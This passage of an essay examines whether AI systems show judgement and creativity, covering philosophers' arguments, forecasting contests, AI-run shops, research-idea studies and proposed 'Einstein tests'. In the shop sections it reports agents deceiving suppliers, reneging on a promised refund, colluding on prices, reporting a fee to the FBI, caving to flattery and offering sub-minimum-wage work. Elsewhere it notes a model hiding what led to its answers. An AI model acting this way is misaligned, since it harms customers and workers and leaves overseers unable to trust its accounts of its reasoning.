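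Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024) quotes the best-known passage on the subject from Weizenbaum's book. Weizenbaum allowed that computers might reach correct decisions in law or psychiatry, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He therefore thought the limits on using computers were ethical. He argued that because nobody knew how to make computers wise, people should not give them tasks that demanded wisdom.

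In a hostile review, John McCarthy took Weizenbaum to be arguing that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976) replied in *A Response to John McCarthy* that he saw no way to put a limit on a computer's intelligence. He argued that a computer learns about the world differently from a person, so its intelligence will always be alien to some human affairs. Separately, he objected to psychotherapy by machine. It might "cure" people, but so did lobotomy, and he believed it would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects.

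Functionalists, who identify a mental ability by its function, whatever performs it, would reply that an alien basis for decisions doesn't matter if the decisions are good. *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) makes this kind of reply. An outsider may lack information but can be fully competent once informed. A foreign doctor may understand an illness better than anyone in the village where it has broken out, and a computer may be good at treating infections even though it can't catch them.

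Moor suggests judging a machine's competence by its record where the standards are clear, as in betting on horses, and by the reasons it gives where they are fuzzy, as when a professor marks essays. His example is MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections. It had more than 200 rules and could show a doctor which of them had led to its advice. In an early trial, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 percent of cases.

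Checking reasons works less well for language models. MYCIN's reasons were the rules it had used, whereas a language model may leave out what led to its answer, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with the hints. A good justification still shows that the decision can be defended, but it is weaker evidence that the next decision will be good. Human judges' written opinions have the same weakness to some extent.

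The functionalist reply also does not address Weizenbaum's worry about patients, because a machine could be as competent as any therapist and still make people think of themselves as objects. He believed that it would, but this is a factual question and he gave no evidence for his answer.

Moor rejects several tempting rules, including one that people should always be able to override a computer. If computers drove much more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever people took over, it might be better not to let them. But he thinks a computer should never choose basic goals and values, such as reducing suffering, because people would have no further goals by which to check its choice. This brings him closer to Weizenbaum than one might expect. The rule is also hard to follow in practice. A program that decides which hospital patients wait longest is weighing one person's pain against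 another's, and if it makes thousands of such decisions, it has in effect set a priority between basic values.

### Smith on having something at stake

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, makes a stronger claim than Weizenbaum's. He argues in *Reckoning and Judgment* that nothing in AI as people conceived of it in 2019 came close to being capable of judgement. He uses "reckoning" for the sort of calculation that computers excel at, and "judgement" for dispassionate thought that is "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and suited to the situation.

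Keer's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) explains the difference with an example from Smith's book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. You tell a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before it does so, a trickster swaps your stick for theirs. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick because it can't distinguish your stick from whatever is in the slot. Smith thinks a system with judgement has to be able to make that distinction, and has to treat the world as the authority when its own description doesn't match it.

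Judgement also requires a system to care. Melanie Mitchell's *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* quotes Smith's complaint that computers represent the world in ways that matter to us but not to them: "They don't give a damn." Mitchell agrees and thinks this is still true of today's language models, which can generate text about their beliefs and desires but have no self for which anything is at stake.

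A functionalist would begin by pointing out that a programmer can have the computer record the USB stick's serial number and refuse to copy the file to any other stick. Someone could forge the number, but a good enough copy of the stick would fool a person too. Smith could answer that it is the programmer, not the computer, who cares which stick it is, but this answer is harder to apply to a system that finds its own mistakes. The models that mastered ARC-AGI-3 wrote down rules for an unfamiliar game and changed them when the game didn't follow them, which looks much like treating the world as the authority.

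A functionalist would say that caring about something means paying attention to it, making an effort for it and giving up other things to protect it. Smith would call this an imitation of caring. He thinks a machine has to care about getting its judgements right in the way that a good judge cares about getting a case right. The judge can care about this without having a stake in who wins, and courts remove judges who do have one.

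As with Searle's Chinese room, a machine might do everything that a person who cares can do, and so be strong AI, while failing Smith's test. Smith's argument bears on strong AI only if not caring eventually affects what a machine does. It might, since a system that doesn't care whether its description fits the world could fail when the world changes in a way nobody prepared it for. But people don't always care either. An official who approves every application without reading it is capable of judgement but isn't using it. The choice between that official and a machine should depend on how often each goes wrong and how much harm follows.

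### Forecasting

Estimation is the easiest kind of judgement to measure. A forecaster gives a probability, and a formula scores it against what happens. One common formula, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. If the real chance of rain each day is 0.3, a person who always says 0.3 will average 0.21, and one who always says 0.5 will average 0.25.

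An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time on 5 September 2026. Other AI systems came second and fifth, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports. The Metaculus website's own bots had finished only 37th in summer 2025 and 33rd in spring 2026, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The best systems combine language models from several companies, which research different parts of a question and then debate the answer. Developers can also give a bot only information from before a past event, check its prediction, adjust it and try again, but people can't practise this way because they can't forget what happened.

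*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) more directly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, down from 1.25 in the spring and 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. If the two teams were equal, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 about 94 percent of the time. Professionals still took the top four individual places on a combined leaderboard. The comparison also overstates how well bots do in general, since a team of all 274 of them lost by about 12 points.

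In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result against superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. *The copier line* casts doubt on part of that test, because on some questions forecasters could see the current betting-market price, itself a good estimate. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it, so matching the superforecasters on these questions takes less insight than it seems to.

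Forecasting bots may succeed because they need less judgement than people do. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, suggests that people often rely on a feel for how things tend to go because proper research would take too long. A machine can do the research. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. If this is right, the machine has replaced some of the human skill with research instead of acquiring it.

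Machines do less well where the useful information isn't written down. In *Fantasy football's AI managers close the gap* (2026), Reuters analysed seven teams that chatbots ran in a game based on the English Premier League. After eight weeks the chatbots averaged 499 points. The average human manager had 502, and the top 1,000 averaged about 75 more than that. The chatbots were as disciplined as the best managers about transfers but worse at picking a captain, whose points count double. A former champion thought that models go wrong mostly in predicting whether a player will play at all, which depends on injuries and on what a real manager is thinking. The sample was small, however.

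### Running a shop

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has proposed a test in which a machine has to turn $100,000 into $1 million of profit. Second Thoughts lists some of the judgement it would need, such as choosing a good idea, knowing when to give up on it, hiring the right people and not letting anyone cheat it. Researchers have tried a more modest test, putting language models in charge of vending machines.

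Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published a simulation called Vending-Bench in February 2025. The agent starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, while the one person who tried it finished with $844. But the model was erratic, and in one run it tried to close the business as a failure, then reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

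A harder version, released in November 2025, lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge and customers who want refunds. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was averaging about $8,000, compared with about $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro, the previous leader. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make roughly $63,000.

Opus 4.6 got its result partly by behaving badly. Told to do whatever it took to maximise its final balance, it promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay, misled suppliers about their rivals' prices, and agreed with competing agents to keep prices up. It sometimes noted that it was in a simulation, so it might behave better with real customers. Even so, the balance measures only how well an agent pursues profit. A decent shopkeeper also has to decide what she won't do for profit, and an agent that held back in the same way would score lower.

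In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs also had a version of Claude run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and didn't take up a customer's offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that it could have bought for $15. Staff talked it into one discount after another, because it put pleasing whoever was talking to it ahead of making a profit.

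In December 2025 Anthropic reported on a second phase, with newer models and better tools. The shop now made money in most weeks. Much of the improvement came from procedures, such as having the agent look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Adding a second agent to act as its boss helped much less. Staff could still persuade the shop's agent to make bad decisions. It was ready to agree a fixed price for onions months ahead until somebody pointed out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. It also offered a person work as a security guard for less than the minimum wage.

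Procedures are a sensible way to run a shop, and human managers rely on them too. But each one replaces a decision with a rule, so the second phase's profits are better evidence of how to run a shop than of judgement. The onion deal shows more about judgement. An experienced shopkeeper might not have known that law either, but would probably have wondered whether a small shop should be making such a deal. Not asking that question was a failure of attention that no forecasting score would have shown.

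### Research taste

Scientists say a colleague has good taste if she tends to choose problems that turn out to be worth solving. Woit's *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* (2022) quotes a warning by the mathematician John von Neumann that fields that lose touch with their practical origins may split into many insignificant branches unless people of very good taste guide them. In the discussion that followed, the mathematician Peter Shor proposed that almost the only sure sign of a worthwhile direction is that its results later turn out to be the tool another field needs. That sign can take decades to appear, so it is useless as a score for training AI.

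Researchers have therefore tested whether models can predict results, which is quicker to check. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues gave language models and 171 neuroscientists pairs of summaries of recent papers, one real and one with altered findings. The models picked the real summary 81 percent of the time, and the scientists did so 63 percent of the time.

The following year Jiaxin Wen, Chenglei Si and colleagues gave models pairs of ideas for AI research and asked which had worked better in experiments. Ordinary models did no better than guessing. But when the researchers trained a model on about 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up related papers, it was right 77 percent of the time. On questions about language processing it scored 64 percent, while experts scored 49 percent, about the same as chance.

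These results suggest that much of what scientists call intuition about experiments can be trained like any other prediction. They also show that human performance can be a low standard. But knowing what will work is only part of knowing what to try. Someone who always chose the experiment most likely to work would usually succeed but learn almost nothing, because a success that was nearly certain teaches very little. In information theory, the result of an experiment with even odds gives one bit of information, while the result of one that is 99 percent certain to succeed gives about 0.08 bits on average.

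Even the even-odds experiment may test the wrong skill. A model could learn to predict which papers other scientists will cite, but citations partly reflect fashion, and von Neumann had in mind the taste that protects a field from its fashions. Eric Lehman, another contributor to the discussion on Woit's blog, was more hopeful, because no person can read everything that goes into training a large model, and somebody who knew what had been useful across all of mathematics might be better at guessing what will be useful next. Nobody has yet tested this properly, because the test would have to wait until it was clear which guesses were right. The little evidence there is comes from single cases such as the Riemann hypothesis, where a person chose the approach.

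### From measured judgement to the rest

When someone has a good record on checkable questions, people often trust them on other questions too. If a doctor's diagnoses keep turning out to be right, people will also listen to her opinion on whether an operation is worth the pain. This is fairly reasonable, because the two abilities tend to go together in people, or at least everyone has some experience of when they don't. There is less reason to expect them to go together in machines, because Chollet's point about skill applies here too, and a machine's good record may only reflect practice on the checkable questions.

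One way to find out is to move gradually away from the checkable questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander asks how quickly AI forecasters' success fades as questions become less ordinary. An ordinary question is whether the Democrats will win the next election, and a less ordinary, conditional one is how likely a stock market crash is if they do. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that models were significantly worse at conditional questions.

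Causal questions are even harder. A bad economy might make the Democrats win and then continue after the election, so a crash after their victory wouldn't show that they had caused it. Nobody can rerun history to check, so the institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. They can load a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. If a system did well on ordinary, conditional and causal questions without special training for each, that would be a fairly good reason to trust its estimates on questions that nobody can check for fifty years.

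A system's accurate forecasts would not be a reason to trust its valuations. Suppose two systems predict equally accurately how long a patient will live with and without an operation. One recommends the operation and the other going home. Their forecasting records can't show which advice is better, because the systems value another six months in hospital differently. The patient can compare each recommendation with what she thinks after talking it over, but that tests whether the system understands her, not whether it has found a correct answer.

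When the valuation is simple, a machine can leave it to the person. It could report that, with a 30 percent chance of rain, the umbrella is worth taking if getting wet is more than about 3.3 times as bad as carrying it. You would then have to trust only its estimate of the chance of rain. The head teacher's decision about the school trip is harder to divide this way, because it involves dozens of valuations, and somebody has to notice that a family borrowed the deposit before anyone can decide how much that matters.

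## Creativity: new combinations, new ideas and new explanations

Judgement is limited to comparing options that somebody has thought of. Thinking of new ones takes creativity, the ability to produce something both new and valuable. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind don't test creativity separately, because researchers disagree about how to measure it. People were already arguing about whether machines could be creative a century before the first modern computer.

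### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She thought it might compose elaborate music if somebody could express the rules of harmony in a suitable form. But she also wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

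In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing answered the objection that a machine's work isn't original because it grew out of what its makers put in. By that standard, he replied, perhaps nobody's work is original, since it may all have grown out of what their teachers taught them. To the weaker objection that machines can never surprise us, he replied that they often surprised him. People who know a set of rules don't necessarily know everything that follows from them. For example, the rules of chess determine which opening move is best, but nobody knows which one it is.

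Surprise is a low standard, though, because a machine can surprise people by malfunctioning. *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, 2001) proposed a stricter one. A machine passes if it produces something by a process it can repeat, and its designers can't explain how it did so from its design and the knowledge they gave it.

This standard made sense for the story-writing programs of the time, whose designers had written the plots and rules themselves and could trace each sentence back to them. It works badly for language models. Nobody can explain in useful detail how a model arrives at a particular sonnet, so on a loose reading any sonnet passes, even a terrible one. On a strict reading, the designers know how the model works because they could follow every multiplication, so no program could pass. The standard also depends on the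 designers as much as on the machine. If researchers found a way to trace the sonnet, the same unchanged model would no longer count as creative.

### Boden's three kinds

The philosopher Margaret Boden asked what a creative person or machine does with existing ideas. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), she distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history, and described three ways of producing either kind.

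- **Combining** familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. *Macbeth describes sleep as knitting up a tangled thread. In the 1990s a program called JAPE made puns by combining words that sound alike: "What do you call a strange market? A bizarre bazaar."*
- **Exploring** what a style or a set of rules allows. *Bach wrote a prelude and fugue in every major and minor key. AlphaGo found moves that strong Go players had overlooked.*
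- **Transforming** the rules, so that people can think of things that were impossible before. *Nineteenth-century mathematicians dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found geometries in which the angles of a triangle don't add up to 180 degrees. A program at the University of Sussex, which was supposed to design an oscillator, designed a radio.*

AlphaGo's best-known move came in March 2016, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board, which most professionals would have thought gave away too much. From what it had learned from human games, AlphaGo estimated the chance of a person choosing this move at one in 10,000. It chose the move anyway because its search and its training against itself indicated the move was good. It won the game, and the match by four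 games to one. In the game Lee won, he played a move that AlphaGo had rated just as unlikely.

AlphaGo's Move 37 was new, surprising and valuable, but it was still a move in an existing game, played to win. In an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, Demis Hassabis, whose company built AlphaGo, asked whether a machine could have invented Go.

The Sussex radio comes closer to transformation. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a program that made random changes to a circuit and kept the versions whose output was most like a steady oscillation. Instead of oscillating, some of the best circuits amplified signals they picked up from nearby computers, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The researchers had not thought of radio waves as part of the problem, so this solution lay outside the space they had in mind. But the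 researchers had to notice that the result was a radio and that this was interesting. Boden had expected that recognising a valuable idea would be harder for machines than producing a new one.

The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins argued in 2006 that transforming a set of rules is another kind of exploring, in a larger space whose points are sets of rules. If so, a machine that can explore might need only a larger space to search. But AlphaGo could tell a good move from a bad one because a game of Go has a winner, and there is no such simple test for a good new geometry.

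### Deutsch's argument

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks that the lack of a test is the whole point. He made his case in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) republished and again in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). It goes roughly like this:

1. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical object, including a brain. AGI is therefore possible.
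2. The ability that sets people apart from all other known things is creating new explanations.
3. People can't extract explanations from observations or receive them ready-made from a teacher. They guess at an explanation (conjecture) and then look for what is wrong with it (criticism).
4. This process has no fixed measure of success, because people also invent and revise their aims as they go.
5. Programmers improve AI in the opposite way. They define an objective that they can test, and they confine the program ever more narrowly to ideas that are likely to meet it.
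6. Nobody knows how to write a program that works in the way described in steps 3 and 4.
7. Improving AI is therefore not progress toward AGI.

A chess program shows what Deutsch means by step 5. Every improvement since Turing's first design has come from focusing the program's search on lines of play that are likely to win. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could instead refuse to play, try for the most interesting position, or invent a different game. In Sana's interview *David Deutsch*, he gives the example of a gardener who keeps guessing what the garden should be while working on it, rather than starting with a fixed idea.

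Deutsch and Siskin, in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, summarise the conclusion as "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI", which is the separation thesis. Deutsch accepts at least its constitutive and evidential readings. The causal reading fits his views less well. He thinks AGI requires a new philosophical idea, perhaps a single one, and he told Sana that language models let him write about twice as fast. If they do the same for other philosophers, they could help somebody find the idea sooner.

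In *Creative blocks*, a discussion of the 2012 essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader objects that creativity must be some form of search, because there is no other way to arrive at an unprecedented solution. Deutsch agrees that people search a space of ideas, but he denies that anybody sets the objective beforehand, since objectives are themselves ideas that people come up with during the search.

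Evolution is a more serious problem for Deutsch. Natural selection has no theories and applies a fixed criterion, keeping whatever helps genes to spread. Yet it produced people, who choose their own aims. Deutsch even argues that it didn't select for innovation. On his account, early humans hardly ever had a new idea, and creativity evolved because it helped them work out what their elders were doing and copy it. If he is right, a process that rewarded copying produced the ability to innovate, and training by reward might also produce abilities it doesn't reward. Step 7 needs the claim that this won't happen, so it isn't enough for Deutsch to reply, correctly, that evolution gives no reason to expect it.

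### A test that Deutsch accepted

In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model called GPT-8 had worked out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile quantum mechanics with Einstein's account of gravity. The model could also tell the story of how it did so, including "why it decided to work on that", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*. Altman asked whether that would be enough. "I think it would, yes," Deutsch answered, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

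This was a real concession, because Deutsch had told Sana that the first sign of AGI would appear in a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is, not in a machine. Now he allowed that a machine's work could convince him, even if the machine was still a language model. But the concession depends on the story. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations" and not about turning prompts into output.

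A model could easily make up a story, since language models are trained on thousands of scientists' memoirs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations usually left out the hints that had led it to its answers. To apply the test, somebody would need a record of what the model had been asked to do and had tried before it settled on quantum gravity. Windows Central adds that a model could solve this problem without being good at a wide range of others, in which case it might be creative and still not be AGI.

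### The results of 2026 against the argument

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Anthropic's model Fable found in July 2026, is short enough to check by hand. The conjecture is about rules that turn some numbers into the same number of new ones, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. If such a rule changes all small volumes by the same factor, and the factor isn't zero, then another rule of the same kind should be able to undo it. Fable's rule, which Levent Alpöge posted during the football World Cup final, turns *x*, *y* and *z* into these three numbers:

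- (1 + *xy*)<sup>3</sup>*z* + *y*<sup>2</sup>(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)<sup>2</sup>*z* + 3*xy*<sup>2</sup>(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*<sup>2</sup>*y* − *x*<sup>3</sup>*z*

This rule doubles every small volume, so the conjecture applies. But it turns both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) into (−1/4, 0, 0). No other rule can undo it, because that rule would have to turn (−1/4, 0, 0) back into two different starting points.

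The mathematician Terence Tao thought it "highly unlikely" that Fable had found the example by brute force, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. In March of that year, the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for weeks. Willison (2026) quotes him praising its "creative problem solving" and admitting that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI.

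Results like these weaken step 5. Anthropic and OpenAI trained their models largely on problems with checkable answers, the method Deutsch said AGI researchers would have to drop. The models learned to make good guesses and discard bad ones, as Claude did with 650 failed ideas about the Riemann hypothesis. Deutsch can't easily exclude mathematics, since he told Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files III*, that mathematical discovery also works by conjecture.

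He could still point out that people chose the problems. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, had suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge. The physicist Andrew Strominger took OpenAI a carefully selected problem about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. Several people had failed to solve it, but they understood it well enough to state it clearly. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and a stronger internal model proved it in 12 hours. In Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), Strominger said that for a moment he felt he was working with "a creative person", but added that this was "all psychological". In Anthropic's (2026) description of this case, people identify the problem and models simplify and generalise.

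Something resembling Altman's test took place on 25 November 2026, when Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at OpenAI, published a proposed quantum theory of gravity that he had developed over several months with GPT-6 Astra. The usual approach treats gravity as small ripples on a fixed background and gives infinite answers. According to Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica*, Chandrasekaran instead considers two events, one after the other, and the region between the light spreading out from the first and the light converging on the second. He describes the edge of that region by how the light rays move and bend, then applies quantum mechanics to it. He gets finite answers and recovers the known formula for black hole entropy. But the theory covers only empty space, one step is plausible but not proved, and it predicts nothing anyone can measure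 at present.

Physicists disagreed sharply about it. Jonathan Oppenheim, who works on a rival theory, wrote that it solved none of the serious problems, and the mathematician Peter Woit called it worthless. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat* also quotes Nirmalya Kajuri, who was impressed that calculations that would once have taken years took only a few months. Even if every line is correct, physicists will have to wait for experiments to test it. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that people already have several sophisticated theories of quantum gravity and lack the evidence to choose between them.

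None of this needs to be settled for Deutsch's purposes. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports Chandrasekaran as saying that the scientist's job is to choose the question, make the physical assumptions and judge which answers matter. Astra therefore has no story of the kind Altman described.

The reply that people still choose the problems is good, but it is narrower than Deutsch's original argument. In 2012 he wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in sixty years and that programs lacked creativity altogether. If the remaining difference is that people choose the problems, then ordinary progress in AI has given machines a good part of what he meant by conjecture and criticism. That difference also depends partly on what people ask machines to do. Mollick told an agent to find an open question in his field, and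 it found one. He had decided that it should look, but universities give doctoral students much the same instruction.

### Ideas on paper and ideas in practice

Famous discoveries by AI models are a biased sample of the models' ideas, because people don't announce the dull ones. Controlled experiments avoid this problem, but most used models that are now outdated.

In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared research ideas from language-processing experts with ideas from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Forty-nine experts each wrote a proposal on one of seven topics, and the system wrote proposals on the same topics. The researchers had a model rewrite all the proposals in the same style to hide their source. Then 79 experts scored them blind from 1 to 10. The system's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the experts' averaged 4.84. The system's ideas scored slightly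 lower for feasibility, and the overall scores were about the same.

The following year the same team randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each to carry out. Of these ideas, 24 came from the system and 19 from experts. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. When new reviewers scored the papers, the scores for the system's ideas fell much more than those for the experts' ideas on every measure, including novelty. The system's ideas no longer led, and the experts' ideas scored higher on several measures.

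Without the follow-up, the first experiment would have looked like a clear win for the machine. Reviewers of a proposal have to guess how the project will turn out, and an idea can seem exciting because nobody has yet found out why it doesn't work. This also limits what a model can learn from people's opinions of its ideas, since it would learn to write proposals that seem exciting but may not work. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far weaker than the models that made the discoveries of 2026, so the result is better evidence about how to test ideas than about what models can do now.

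Psychologists more often measure divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. In the Divergent Association Task, you name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program takes the first seven valid ones and measures how far apart each of the 21 pairs is, judging by how often the words turn up in similar contexts:

score = 100 × average distance between the words

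One test of creativity asks for words that are as far apart in meaning as possible. "Cat" and "dog" are close together, while "cat" and "treaty" are far apart. In a study published in January 2026, Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues used this test to compare language models with 100,000 people. GPT-4 beat the average person, but the more creative half of the people had a higher average score than any of the models, and the top tenth scored higher still.

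It isn't obvious how much this has to do with creativity, since the test scores how different the answers are and not how good they are. GPT-4's score went up when the researchers made it choose its words more randomly, and a program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary would probably do well too. The test may work better for people, who can't easily choose at random and have to think of each word.

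### Many answers, but the same ones

A model can do well on such tests and still give everyone much the same answer. For their 2025 paper *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked each of 25 language models 50 times to write a metaphor about time. The 1,250 answers fell into two main groups, a larger one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver.

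Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found a similar effect on people who use these models. In 2024 they had about 300 people write very short stories, and let some of them ask GPT-4 for up to five ideas. Readers rated the stories written with five ideas about 8 percent more novel than the stories written without help, and the least creative writers gained the most. But the stories written with GPT-4's ideas were also more alike.

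In Boden's terms, an idea can be new to the person who asks for it without being new in history, and that person can't tell the difference. The system in Si's first experiment also repeated ideas. It produced 4,000 on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct.

Repetition matters less when a machine can check its own answers than when people use it to choose what to work on. If 3,800 of 4,000 attempted proofs are copies of one another, the copies waste computing, but one good proof among the other 200 is enough. If a thousand scientists each ask the same model for a promising problem, they may end up working on only a few, and nobody will learn what the other problems would have led to.

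### General relativity from a 1911 library

heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports Hassabis's view that it isn't enough for AI to settle a conjecture and that it should produce groundbreaking conjectures of its own. He has suggested testing for this with history. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis calls this the Einstein test. In June 2026 Reed Albergotti thought that current models would probably fail, as he wrote in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*.

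The date is a good choice because much of the material for general relativity was already in print. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. But there was no large set of new measurements to search for patterns, so the discovery is hard to attribute to pattern-finding. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, uses general relativity as a case study for this reason. He thinks language models have mastered induction, which finds patterns in data, and are fast mastering deduction, which works out what follows from assumptions. But he argues that they have no mechanism for abduction, which is thinking of a new explanation.

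To pass, a model should produce equations that agree with Newton's where gravity is weak and that also give two numbers. One is the unexplained part of the shift in Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds per century, which has to come out of the theory without any adjustment. The other is how much the Sun bends starlight that just grazes it:

angle = 4*GM* ÷ (*c*<sup>2</sup>*R*)

Here *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* and *R* are the mass and radius of the Sun, and *c* is the speed of light. The answer is about 1.75 arcseconds. In 1911 Einstein published a prediction with a 2 in place of the 4, which gives half that angle. So a model that only repeated what it had read would get this wrong.

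The test also depends on what the researchers ask. Asking for a theory in which gravity is the curvature of space and time would give away the answer. They could instead ask the model to reconcile gravity with special relativity, which still gives it the problem, although several physicists already knew of that problem in 1911. The hardest version would give the model the library and ask what physicists should work on next. Only this version tests the ability Deutsch thinks machines lack.

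Several people have built models that could, in principle, take some form of the test. Michael Hla trained one on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from before 1900, according to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a larger one whose training text ends two years after Hassabis's date. Neither is a fair test of what modern methods can do. Hla's model has 3.3 billion connection strengths, and Meta trained its fairly small Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 700 times as much text as Hla used. There may not be enough surviving writing from before 1911 to train a model as capable as today's best, so a model could fail because it had too little training text rather than because it lacked creativity.

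Success would raise the opposite doubt, that the model had seen the answer. A scanned book with the wrong date, a modern editor's introduction to an old paper or a single footnote about Einstein could be enough to reveal it. Modern knowledge can also leak in after the main training, when developers teach the model to answer questions with examples written by modern people or models. Because the researchers know the answer, they may also respond to promising remarks with helpful questions, or pick the one output in ten thousand that sounds like relativity.

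Researchers check for leaks of later text into the training data by measuring how well a model predicts text from before and after its cutoff. The 1913 model did about 30 percent worse on later text, as one would hope. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840, shows that such a gap is weak evidence against a leak. The researchers tested several models on the annals of the Qing dynasty. General-purpose models did equally well on events before and after 1840. Models trained on older texts did about 9 percent worse on the later events, whether or not their training data stopped at 1840, and one of those models had been trained on the annals. An average over thousands of paragraphs would also not reveal a single leaked footnote.

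According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objects that the standard is too high for AGI, and thinks a machine that passed would be a superintelligence because Einstein was so exceptional. He has a point, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 failed this test. A pass without leaks would be very strong evidence of creativity, but a fail would not show that a machine was less creative than most physicists.

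We would learn more about machines that fall short of Einstein from a test with many smaller discoveries. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether AI systems can rediscover known breakthroughs, including evolution and quantum mechanics. The system could ask for experiments, and the testers would turn down any that had been impossible at the time. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite important discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical terms, which makes it harder for a model to recall the answer. A model may still recognise a familiar problem by its structure, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with planning puzzles in which the names were random strings.

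The surest way to prevent leaks is to ask about a world that has never existed, because the machine can't have read the answer. Programmers could simulate a universe with its own laws, let the machine run experiments in it, and see whether it could explain the results. ARIA (2026), a British government research funding agency, has begun to explore whether AI scientists can infer new rules of a universe. But the programmers would have to write the laws first, and they might find it hard to think of any as strange as general relativity.

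## What automated work shows about the capacities left over

Most jobs need some reasoning, planning, judgement and creativity, along with many abilities that are not considered higher-order. If machines lack the higher-order capacities, the work left to people after a wave of automation should consist largely of tasks that need those capacities. Economists have made predictions of this kind since 2003, with mixed results.

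### Sorting jobs into tasks

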